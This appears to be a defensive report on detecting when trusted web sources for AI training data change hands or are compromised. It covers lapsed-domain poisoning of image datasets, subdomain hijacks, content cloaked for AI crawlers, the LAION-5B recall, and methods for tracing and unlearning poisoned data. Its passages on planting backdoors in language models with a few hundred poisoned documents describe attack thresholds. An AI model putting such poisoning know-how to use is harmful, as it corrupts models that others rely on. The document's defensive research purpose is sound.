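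### The search for attacks on CC3M and LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence that someone had already bought lapsed domains to poison an image dataset. In such an attack, they expected the images on a domain to have changed since the dataset's release and the domain to have a new owner. They checked ownership using the latest purchase date in WHOIS, the public registration records.

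Comparing an image's cryptographic hash with the original's reveals any change, including harmless resizing. Another method uses CLIP, a model that represents similar pictures with similar lists of numbers. Comparing these numbers avoids many false alarms, but an attacker might be able to make a different picture that still passes as similar.

For CC3M, the researchers had the original files. Among domains with more than ten images, only one had both a new owner and images that no longer resembled the originals. It belonged to a squatter who responded to every image request with an advertisement. When the researchers used exact hashes instead, they flagged two more domains, but both were false alarms. The domains' DNS records had lapsed temporarily, but their owners had not changed, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

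For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP embeddings of the original images. They compared the November 2021 release with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if its similarity score was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By April, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains (73%) had at least one changed image. The number of changed images was 175 million in April and 183 million in August. If websites were changing images at a steady rate, the increase would probably have been larger, so the threshold may have been strict enough to pick up small differences in how the copies were made.

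No domain in LAION-400M had both signs. The researchers also sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and none looked malicious.

### Why the combination worked, and what it misses

Requiring both signs reduces false alarms because their harmless causes are mostly unrelated. For example, a site that recompresses its pictures is no more likely than other sites to lose its domain. But anyone who buys a lapsed domain to replace its images will produce both signs, so the researchers could still detect this attack.

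Checking for a change of owner probably narrowed the list of domains more than checking for changed images did. In LAION-400M, the image check flagged 73% of domains. If image changes and ownership changes were unrelated, applying that check to a list of domains with new owners would remove only 27% of them. It would probably remove fewer, since new owners usually replace the content. A content check is more useful when it ignores harmless changes, as the CLIP comparison did for CC3M.

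The combination can't detect someone who breaks into a working site or takes over a forgotten subdomain, because the domain's owner stays the same. It also misses an attacker who replaces images after one download and restores them before the next. In CC3M, the search left out domains with ten or fewer images. If an attacker replaced an image before the dataset's makers first stored it, the comparison would treat the replacement as the original.

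The search is therefore good evidence that nobody had bought lapsed domains to poison these two datasets on a noticeable scale by the time of the checks. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of tampering.

### Registration records

There is no complete public history of who has held each domain. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) pieced together partial histories from three sources. RDAP, a system for looking up registration records, usually gives the date when the current registration began. Zone files, which some registries publish daily, list the active domains under an ending such as .com. The third source was a daily DNS lookup of each domain.

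They treated a new registration date in RDAP as the start of a new registration. When they had no date, they looked for a gap of at least 80 days in the zone files, because a generic domain takes about that long to go from expiry to deletion. A shorter gap may only mean that the owner had a technical problem.

Each source is incomplete. Estonia's .ee has no RDAP server, and Germany's .de leaves out registration dates. Most country-code registries don't share their zone files. If someone registers a domain moments after its deletion, there is no long gap to detect, so only the RDAP registration date reveals the change. Registries also limit RDAP requests, but the researchers have completed 149 million since 2023, covering 113 million domains.

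The most serious gap is that registration records don't show a private sale, like that of TUAW, because the sale doesn't reset the registration date and the owners' names are hidden.

A data team that can make only a limited number of requests can time them for when domains are most likely to lapse. In two of the systems that Thottungal Valapu and colleagues studied, most domains that lapsed did so just after an anniversary of their registration, most often the first. The researchers therefore recommend rechecking each domain once a year, counting from its registration date.

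A simpler rule is to be suspicious of any recently registered domain. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) examined how often this rule would interfere with ordinary websites. It used ten Common Crawl releases covering about a year to find the most recently registered domain that each of 85 home pages linked to. Forty-five of the sites never added a link to a newer domain. Most of the others did so only occasionally, such as when the US Postal Service linked to a new site about parcel lockers. The exception was kottke.org, an old blog that constantly links to new sites.

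The rule would probably work well for a settled list of trusted sources, where a new registration date should be rare, but much less well for a general crawl, where new sites appear all the time.

### DNS settings and certificates

*Domijn* (2026), a study of domain security in the Netherlands, advises organisations to watch their DNS records and registration data, because a change can be a sign of tampering. An outsider can look up the same records, but only the organisation knows whether it planned the change. Moving a site to a new hosting company may change the same settings a hijacker would.

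Another public source is the logs where companies that issue web certificates record them. A new certificate for a subdomain that has been quiet for years may mean that someone has taken it over. According to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, issuers produced 1.9 billion certificates in about six and a half months, or nearly 10 million a day. A data team can check only the entries for its own sources, but most of those will be routine renewals.

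Renewals will also become more frequent. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, plans to cut the default life of its certificates from 90 days to 45 by 2027. The shorter life limits how long a former owner can misuse an old certificate, but it will roughly double the number of routine entries.

### Comparing content on three million subdomains

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) uses content to find hijacked subdomains of companies, universities and governments. Monitoring began in January 2020 with 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud services and had grown to 3.1 million three years later.

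They checked each name weekly by downloading its home page. If the page was inconclusive, they also requested the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages. Making both requests for all 3.1 million names would mean about 6.2 million requests a week, or ten a second, which anyone who already runs a large crawler could manage.

Change alone was a poor sign of hijacking, because legitimate owners also change their pages. The researchers instead looked for similar changes on many sites within a short time, and then read the new pages themselves. From the hijacked pages, they extracted features such as keywords, a sudden switch of language, or a sitemap that had grown by 100 kilobytes. One group of hijacked pages had the same spelling mistake in a "coming soon" notice. The researchers tested each set of features on sites they knew to be harmless and discarded any set that caused false alarms.

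This method detected 20,904 hijacks. Keywords alone were enough to identify about 30% of the hijacked sites, and another 10% required keywords plus clues such as links to the attackers' other sites. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days, long enough for a monthly crawl to visit at least twice.

The method depends on attackers reusing their material. Three-quarters of the abuse was meant to manipulate search rankings, which involves large numbers of similar pages. Someone who took over one subdomain and published a few original articles would probably go unnoticed, so the true number of hijacks may be higher.

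A data team can also compare stored crawls, which requires no new requests to the sites. But crawls have many gaps. In a study by So and colleagues, only 85 of 450 sites had a usable copy of the home page in all ten Common Crawl releases. Some sites had blocked the crawler, while others had redirected it to an address it hadn't stored. A page that is missing from the latest crawl may therefore still be online and unchanged.

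### EchoLoc

EchoLoc, a system built by Muzammil and colleagues, finds re-registered domains and assesses what their new holders have put on them. It uses a frequently updated feed of WHOIS records. When a domain appears as newly registered, EchoLoc searches for an older record with an earlier creation date. Over 32 days in the summer of 2025, it found 1.5 million re-registered domains, about 1% of the 144.6 million new registrations.

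The researchers focused on domains that people were still trying to reach. Customers of Infoblox, a security company that answers DNS lookups for many businesses, had looked up 66,000 of the re-registered domains. Infoblox already had information about 43,000 of these, which left 23,000 for EchoLoc to examine.

EchoLoc downloaded each site's code and took a screenshot, which worked for 88% of the domains. It grouped pages that looked alike, such as error messages and "launching soon" notices, and examined only one page from each group, which cut the work by 55%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated how threatening each page looked and explained why. A final classifier, trained on 2,000 domains that a security professional had labelled by hand, combined these ratings with features of the code and the screenshot.

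| Information used | Share of malicious sites caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code and screenshot | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-4o's assessment | 97% | 84% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

As in the search of the image datasets, the combination worked better than either part. With both kinds of information, EchoLoc wrongly flagged about 1% of the benign sites.

The researchers combined EchoLoc's results with Infoblox's existing information and classed 9,171 of the 66,000 domains (13.9%) as malicious and the rest as benign. Of the 3,841 malicious sites that EchoLoc itself identified, 3,039 were about gambling. One, which had belonged to a local golf club since 1998, now offered a slot-machine app. Another had been the official website of a scientific conference.

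The "benign" label is misleading for a data team because EchoLoc screens for sites that could harm visitors and treats categories such as blogs as low-risk. It would probably have labelled The Hairpin's machine-written successor benign. It also counts blank and half-built pages as benign, so the 86.1% doesn't mean that most re-registered domains are fit for training.

Most data teams couldn't copy the whole system, because it relies on Infoblox's private records of its customers' lookups. Those customers are businesses, so the records may miss sites that people mainly visit from home. The part that finds re-registrations needs only a WHOIS feed with enough history.

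### How base rates affect an alarm

An alarm is more likely to be right in a group where bad domains are common. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*, by the consulting firm Interisle (2026), found that of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com, security companies had put 8.5 million, or 10%, on blocklists by May 2026. About 98% of the blocklisted domains seemed to have been malicious from the start, and hackers had probably broken into the rest.

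A rule that rejected every new domain would therefore be wrong about 90% of the time. Interisle projects that the true share of malicious domains may be closer to 20%, because blocklists are incomplete and some domains are added to them late. Even at 20%, four out of five new domains would be harmless.

The share also depends heavily on the domain ending. It was 4.9% for .com and 34.6% for .top. The table below applies EchoLoc's rates, 95% of malicious sites caught and 1% of benign ones wrongly flagged, to groups with different shares. The last two rows are illustrations.

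| Group of domains | Share that is malicious | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| New .top domains | 34.6% | 98% |
| All new generic domains | 10% | 91% |
| New .com domains | 4.9% | 83% |
| A list with one bad domain in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| A list with one bad domain in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

These figures are rough because EchoLoc's error rates come from re-registered domains and might be worse elsewhere. An allowlist of old, respected sites probably belongs near the bottom of the table, where most alarms would be false. If the data team first picks out the sites with a new registration date, it can run the same check on a much smaller group with a higher share of bad domains, so an alarm is more likely to be correct.

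These shares cover phishing, malware, scams and similar abuse. Nobody has counted the domains that people register to influence AI training, but there are probably far fewer of them. Most correct alarms would be for ordinary scam and gambling pages, which a data team would want to remove anyway.

Blocklists can also be slow. Interisle found that 2.32 million domains registered in 2024 were added to a blocklist only between June and December 2025. Some criminals leave a domain unused for months because security companies are more suspicious of new ones. A data team that checks blocklists when it collects a page should therefore check them again before training.

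### Accounts, reversions and ratings

Unusual behaviour by an account can be a sign that someone else has taken it over, but programs that detect a change of author still raise many false alarms. Normal behaviour doesn't rule out a problem either. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, lets publishers release work under a domain name once they prove they control it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 cases in which new versions kept appearing under such a name after the domain had lapsed and someone had re-registered it.

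Some of these publishers may be the original developers, who no longer needed the domain. Others could be new holders using the old name's reputation. The publishing record alone isn't enough to tell them apart, so someone would have to compare the software's digital signatures and contents across versions.

A data team that uses later reversions and outside ratings leaves most of the checking to other people. But it has to wait for their judgements, which cover only problems that someone has noticed. The wait may be a day for most bad edits on English Wikipedia, or more than two years for a rating like CNET's.

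### Fetching the same page twice

The content checks so far rely on the checker getting the same page as everyone else. Some sites show crawlers a different page, much as the pages on the hijacked CDC subdomain showed different content to visitors who used a VPN. A data team can look for this by fetching a page again from another network, with a program that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

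The difficulty is that many pages differ between any two visits, because of rotating headlines, advertisements and personal recommendations. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, dealt with this by measuring the ordinary variation first. Their system, PARALLAX, fetches a page as the Chrome browser, then under the names of various AI programs and other visitors, and then as Chrome again. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two Chrome copies and $p$ is the copy sent to an AI program, the unexplained difference is

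$$\Delta = \min\big(\delta(r_1,p),\ \delta(r_2,p)\big) - \delta(r_1,r_2)$$

where $\delta$ is a distance between two texts, from 0 for the same wording to 1 for nothing in common. Suppose the Chrome copies differ by 0.10, and the AI program's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12. The unexplained difference is then only 0.02. A separate measure looks for added text.

PARALLAX also makes a third Chrome request at a random point between the other two. This copy should differ from the other two only by chance, so the researchers used it to set the alarm threshold. This step cut the share of sites that looked different by chance alone from 7.2% to below 1%, and the system still found 97% of the differences the researchers had planted on test sites.

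Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 74% returned the same page to a request under the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching program as to Chrome, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused the request. Only 5.7% refused an unknown bot. Text written only for AI programs was rare, so a data team will probably more often lose a trusted source altogether, or store an error message in place of its articles, than collect such text.

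The researchers imitated AI companies' crawlers but couldn't send requests from the companies' own network addresses, which some sites check. Anthropic's real page-fetching program received 77% of the pages that the imitation had failed to get. A site could also show special content only to a company's real crawler, which an imitation would miss. A data team that runs its own crawler can include that crawler in the comparison, but a team that relies on Common Crawl can't.

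Each set of requests takes one to two minutes because PARALLAX waits two seconds between visits to the same site. Checking a whole crawl this way would be impractical, but a team could check a sample of its most important sources.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partners in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. A gradual change is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the system.

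The agencies wrote this rule about the accuracy of AI systems in use and the data that flows into them. Even there, one of their examples of drift is a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would normally happen all at once. The rule is less reliable still for sources of training data.

Sudden changes to a source can be legitimate. If a publisher buys a local newspaper's website and moves it to its own servers over a weekend, the DNS records, certificates and layout all change at once, and some of the writers may leave. A rule that treats sudden changes as a sign of attack would flag this sale. The CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in a single day, without any intruder. In LAION-400M, each changed image was replaced in one step, but researchers found no attack behind the 175 million changes.

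Monitoring for abrupt changes can miss a patient insider. Jia Tan would have looked like a steady contributor to XZ Utils, and the version with the backdoor arrived as a normal update.

A sale can also be the start of an attack. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a buyer who acquired a company that made add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for running websites. From outside, the purchase would have looked much like an honest one, but the new owner released versions of the company's software with a backdoor. The software had more than 20,000 active installations.

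The speed of a change is still worth recording because it affects how a team can find it. An abrupt change has a clear date and shows up when the team compares two consecutive copies. A gradual change may be almost invisible from month to month, so the team also needs to compare new copies with much older ones. To tell drift from compromise, the team has to find out who made the change and whether they had the right to make it.

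### Signals for each kind of change

The delays in this table assume that a data team is already watching the source and has an earlier copy.

| Kind of change | Signals that would show it | Likely delay | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | A new registration date together with new content; a long gap in the zone files | Days if RDAP gives the date, otherwise 80 days or more | The old owner let the domain lapse, recovered it and redesigned the site |
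| Subdomain takeover | A sudden change of language, keywords or sitemap, especially if unrelated sites change in the same way; a new certificate | About a week with weekly checks | The organisation has reused an old subdomain |
| Hijacked account | A change in posting rate, subject or style; later deletions or a suspension | Minutes for famous accounts, possibly months for quiet ones | The owner has returned after a break or started using a chatbot |
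| Edit just before a snapshot | A reversion in the later edit history | Usually within a day on English Wikipedia, often longer on small wikis | Editors reverted a good edit during an argument |
| Slow drift | Differences between copies made years apart; lower outside ratings; news of a sale or layoffs | Months or years | The source has changed its style or subjects but is as accurate as before |
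| Content shown only to crawlers | Differences between copies fetched as a crawler and as a browser, beyond the page's normal variation | Until the next paired fetch | The page differs between any two visits |

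## What to do when a trusted source has changed

When a data team is alerted that a source may have changed, it rarely knows what has happened. The safest first step is to keep the source's new material out of the dataset but continue storing it separately. If the alert was false, the team can add the stored pages to the dataset a few days later, having lost almost nothing. Deleting the pages would destroy evidence of what changed and when.

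The team then has to work out when the source changed, decide which pages from before the change to keep, find the datasets and models that used the rest, and warn other users. All of this depends on records the team made when it collected the pages.

| Step | Records the team needs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hold new material | The full address, including any subdomain, and the account identifier | One bad subdomain or account forces the team to block a whole site |
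| Date the change | The time of collection and hash of every copy | The team has to trust the dates shown on pages, which a new owner can invent |
| Sort the older material | The stored copies themselves | An old article looks the same as one that a new owner has rewritten |
| Trace its use | The version of each dataset and filter, and the datasets behind each model | Nobody can tell which models learned from the pages |
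| Tell other users | The affected addresses and dates, and a way to reach the users | Old copies stay in use |

The filter version is useful because a source can influence a dataset without supplying any of its pages. GPT-3's developers, for instance, used Wikipedia as an example of good text when they trained their quality classifier. If a source used this way turns out to be bad, the team has to retrain the classifier as well as drop the source's pages.

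### Dating the change

The change happened between the last good copy and the first bad one. Suppose a team's copy of a site from 3 March looks normal and its copy from 6 May consists of machine-written articles. Everything collected between those dates is doubtful, so the cautious cut-off is 3 March. Gaps in the crawls lengthen this period, but a registration record, news of a sale or a statement from an account's owner can help narrow down when the change happened.

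Control of a source and the quality of its content can change at different times. Red Ventures bought CNET two years before the site began publishing machine-written articles, and Wikipedia's editors rated the period in between separately. A data team can likewise keep content from that period but give it less weight. For some sources, such as the Scots Wikipedia articles written by someone who couldn't speak Scots, no date separates reliable content from unreliable content.

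### Freezing a source or dropping it

Freezing a source means keeping the copies from before the change and collecting nothing more. This works for a site like The Hairpin, whose original writers have left, because the team loses nothing by stopping. It works much less well for the CDC, which still publishes new disease statistics, because the frozen ones would go out of date. For the CDC, the team could freeze only the disputed pages and hold back new copies of the others until someone has compared them with the old ones.

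A frozen copy also keeps any mistakes that the source later corrected. A pipeline like Olmo 3's, which keeps the latest copy of each duplicated page, may discard the frozen copy unless the team applies the cut-off date before removing duplicates.

Dropping the whole domain is simpler and probably the right choice for most of the web, since a dataset with millions of domains loses very little when one is removed. Working out the date of a change takes staff time, but it may be worth the time for a source with a large and valuable archive, like CNET's, or for one of the few sources in a small language.

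### The recall of LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses, went through a recall that its makers documented in detail. The problem seems to have been faulty filtering rather than drift or compromise, but the repair involved the same steps.

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. The researchers found them mainly by comparing fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, without viewing the images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Some of the images came from mainstream social media sites, so a list of trusted domains might well have let them in.

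LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline the same day. In its notice, LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary. LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the report from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair about the order of the steps, because makers who hear about a problem first can withdraw a dataset before everyone else learns what it contains.

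LAION then obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. LAION had hashes of its own images only because Carlini and colleagues' work on lapsed domains had led it to compute them in March 2023, as a defence against swapped images.

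The comparison found 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. LAION calls this an upper limit on the links to material its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. There could be more such material, because exact hashes don't match resized copies and no list includes unreported images.

LAION also made a much broader cut, removing about 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset) that had both a very high score from an automated safety classifier and suspicious words in their text. Other users can clean their old copies by deleting whatever is missing from the new version. Because the cut removed roughly 29,000 entries for every link on the lists, comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which few links were illegal. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million entries.

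The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal. Even a careful clean-up can miss things. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found a lot of personal information in another popular web-scraped dataset, despite efforts to remove it.

The models took longer to deal with than the dataset. The Stanford report called for an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to be removed from legitimate platforms, according to Fortune (2023). The model stayed on Hugging Face until the day before Re-LAION-5B came out, when the company Runway removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a researcher had asked Runway about the model a few days earlier. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no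 longer maintained. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use it.

### Copies that stay in use

LAION asked everyone with an old copy to delete or clean it, but could not make them. Earlier withdrawals suggest that many people keep using their old copies.

The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two image datasets for recognising faces and people, withdrew them in April 2019. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, checked a fifth of the papers that cited the datasets or versions derived from them. In the papers from 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses in all the citing papers from that year. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from file-sharing and archive sites, and twenty code repositories offered models trained on it.

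Some of these users may not have known about the withdrawal. The MS-Celeb-1M website showed only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that no standard process exists for withdrawing a dataset, and that the makers gave no reason in three of six well-known cases. Withdrawing research datasets is still rare, according to *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*.

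A legal order doesn't recover the copies either. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3, a collection of about 191,000 pirated books, offline in July 2023, but Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* notes that copies had already spread.

A data team can at least keep the dataset's page online with a clear notice. The notice should give the affected addresses and dates, the reason, and whether users should delete or replace the material. A file listing only the changes, like LAION's, saves users from downloading the whole dataset again.

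### Tracing a model's behaviour to its data

If a team knows that a source has become unreliable, it can look up in its records which models were trained on it. Tracing a model's strange behaviour back to the data is much harder.

The main tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if it had trained without a particular example. For a training example $z$ and a test text $z'$, the estimate is

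$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on a text, $\nabla L$ describes how that error changes as the model's parameters change, and $H$ describes how the average error over the training data curves around the finished model. A high value suggests that $z$ helped the model predict $z'$. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large language model, so researchers use approximations.

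Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these methods. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second set without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first set learned the fact or pattern, a good method should point to the removed sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

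Earlier results on much larger models are no better. Ruis and colleagues, whose work Sindlinger and colleagues review, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated a fact. A data team should therefore probably start by searching for the words of a false claim. Checking influence estimates by retraining also takes a lot of computation, about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

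*Delta-Influence* (2024) is more encouraging. Its method starts with as little as one input that a poisoned model gets wrong, traces the error to training examples, and retrains without them. This removed several kinds of poisoning. Deliberate poison often has a consistent pattern, such as a trigger, which may make it easier to trace than a false claim that appears in many wordings.

### Removing bad data after training

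*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. *Untraining* removes the effect of particular examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. *Unlearning* removes a whole behaviour, including what the model learned from similar examples elsewhere. If a newspaper's new owner published a false story that a hundred other sites also carried, untraining the newspaper's pages might leave the model almost as likely to repeat the story.

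Retraining from scratch without the bad data removes its effect completely, but only if the team has found all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some is missed. They gave 1% of the images in a training set a small white pattern and a wrong label, so that the model mislabelled any picture with the pattern. Retraining failed to fix the model even when they removed 80% of the altered images. In a set of 50,000 images, that leaves 100 altered ones, which can evidently be enough to cause the mislabelling.

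The text experiments by Souly and colleagues point the same way. If a source supplied $n$ poisoned documents and the team finds a share $\alpha$ of them, the number left is

$$r = n(1-\alpha)$$

In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. If there were 1,000 poisoned documents, removing 75% would leave 250, enough for a working backdoor, while removing 90% would leave 100 and might prevent it. This is a good reason to drop everything a source published after the change, not only the pages that look wrong. The team loses some harmless pages but doesn't have to recognise each poisoned one.

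Other methods adjust the finished model. Goel and colleagues tested one called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the known bad examples. It removed the effect of the white pattern when they had identified only 10% of the altered images. But it reduced the model's accuracy on other images, and it failed completely when the bad data consisted of two classes with swapped labels. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and cut its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

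*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) needs only a small set of corrupted examples and no access to the original training data. In outline, it trains the model further on the bad examples, measures how the parameters move, and then moves them the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original parameters, $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ for the parameters after the extra training, and $\lambda$ for the size of the correction. The method worked on both random labelling errors and backdoors.

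The broadest test is more discouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight removal methods the full list of poisoned examples, which a real team would rarely have. They tried several kinds of poisoning on image classifiers and language models, and no method removed them all. One of their tests adds faint random noise $\xi$ to some training examples and later checks the model for traces of it, using

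$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ describes how the model's error changes with the input and $\epsilon$ is the strength of the noise. If a method has really removed the examples, $I$ should average zero. The test is useful because a model can seem cured in its answers and still carry traces of the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods so far offer little benefit over retraining.

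Retraining a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so few teams would do it for one bad source. It makes sense to test first whether the source affected the model. Planted preferences mostly faded after instruction tuning in the larger of the small models that Graf and colleagues studied, and many changed sources probably leave no measurable trace. If the source did have an effect, the developer can train the model further on accurate text about the subject and leave the source out of the next model. A developer who added the source late in training can also go back to a version saved before that point. Ordinary web pages are usually scattered through the whole training run, so going back to an earlier version doesn't work for them.

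### What the NSA and its partners recommend

In May 2025, the NSA published guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and it is not legally binding.

It recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, so that people can add entries but can't alter old ones without detection. A resized image, for example, gets a new entry instead of replacing the old one. If the database fails its check before a training run, the team should stop and audit it. The makers of index datasets should also download the content they list from time to time, and remove or flag whatever has changed.

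An append-only record can conflict with a duty to delete. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said European law required the immediate deletion of the abuse material. The guidance allows old material to be deleted, but only because it is no longer relevant. One solution is to delete the content but keep an entry with its hash and the date and reason for removal.

The NSA and its partners also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A supplier who has never checked its sources could honestly sign such a statement, because it covers only compromises the supplier knows about. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the checks and their dates, and the agencies do say that suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work.

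The guidance also suggests adding more clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this has looked much less promising since Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### Agreement among many sites

The guidance is not entirely consistent about trusted sources. It advises using only authoritative sources where possible, but for web crawls it calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For crawls, it recommends relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues had proposed the same approach in 2023 and left the details to later work.

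The protection depends on the sites being independent. Suppose each site has a probability $p$ of carrying a false claim, and the team requires $k$ sites to agree. If there is a probability $c$ that all $k$ sites copied the claim from one origin, then the probability that they all carry it is

$$P = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^{k}$$

If $p$ is 1% and the three sites are independent, a false claim would pass one time in a million. If there is even a 10% chance that the sites share an origin, it would pass about one time in a thousand. These figures are illustrative, but copying is very common on the web. The Pravda network is one example, and The Hairpin's new owner runs many other sites. Honest newspapers also print the same agency reports.

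Counting owners instead of domains would help, although many owners hide their names. The team could also count only pages it collected before the source changed. It has to count before removing duplicates, because afterwards only one copy of each page is left.

Even if we could count independent sites perfectly, requiring several to agree would discard a lot of good text. A local paper may be the only one to report on a council meeting, and a new scientific result first appears in one place. The bridge article on a specialist engineering site might fail the test for the same reason. Languages with few websites would lose the most. Common mistakes would still pass easily, and on subjects that reliable media ignore, the only sites that agree may be those repeating a false story.

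Agreement with other sources seems more useful for checking doubtful pages than as a requirement for including a page in a dataset. If a site has just been sold, a team could release any held-back pages whose main claims agree with older, unrelated sources, and have someone read the rest. An unsupported claim would then delay a page without automatically excluding it.

### Public logs and developers' disclosures

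A private record protects a team against its own mistakes and against intruders, but outsiders have to take the team's word for it. Carlini and colleagues proposed public logs of datasets, modelled on the logs for web certificates. In a simple version, each entry $e_n$ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so anyone with an earlier copy of the log would notice. Users could also confirm that they had all received the same list of addresses, captions and image hashes.

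No log of this kind is in general use for training data. Re-LAION-5B partly serves the purpose, since users can compare the new list with the old one, but LAION alone controls both. Hugging Face's version histories are closer because each version's identifier depends on its contents, but an owner can still delete a dataset along with its history. A public log wouldn't show whether an entry was true or whether a domain had changed hands before the first hash.

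Developers differ in how much they disclose. LAION, which campaigns for open datasets, complained in 2024 that the makers of closed models, and of downloadable ones such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, didn't reveal how they built their datasets. The Olmo 3 team published how it built its dataset, but the main filters it used don't check who holds a domain.

Developers must now disclose some information about their training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 template for training data summaries, developers of general-purpose models list the main domains they crawled and the period of collection. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires developers to disclose when they collected their data and whether they cleaned it. Neither requires a developer to say whether it checked for changes of ownership. Still, someone who knows when a site was sold can compare that date with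 the collection period and ask the developer which copies of the site it used.
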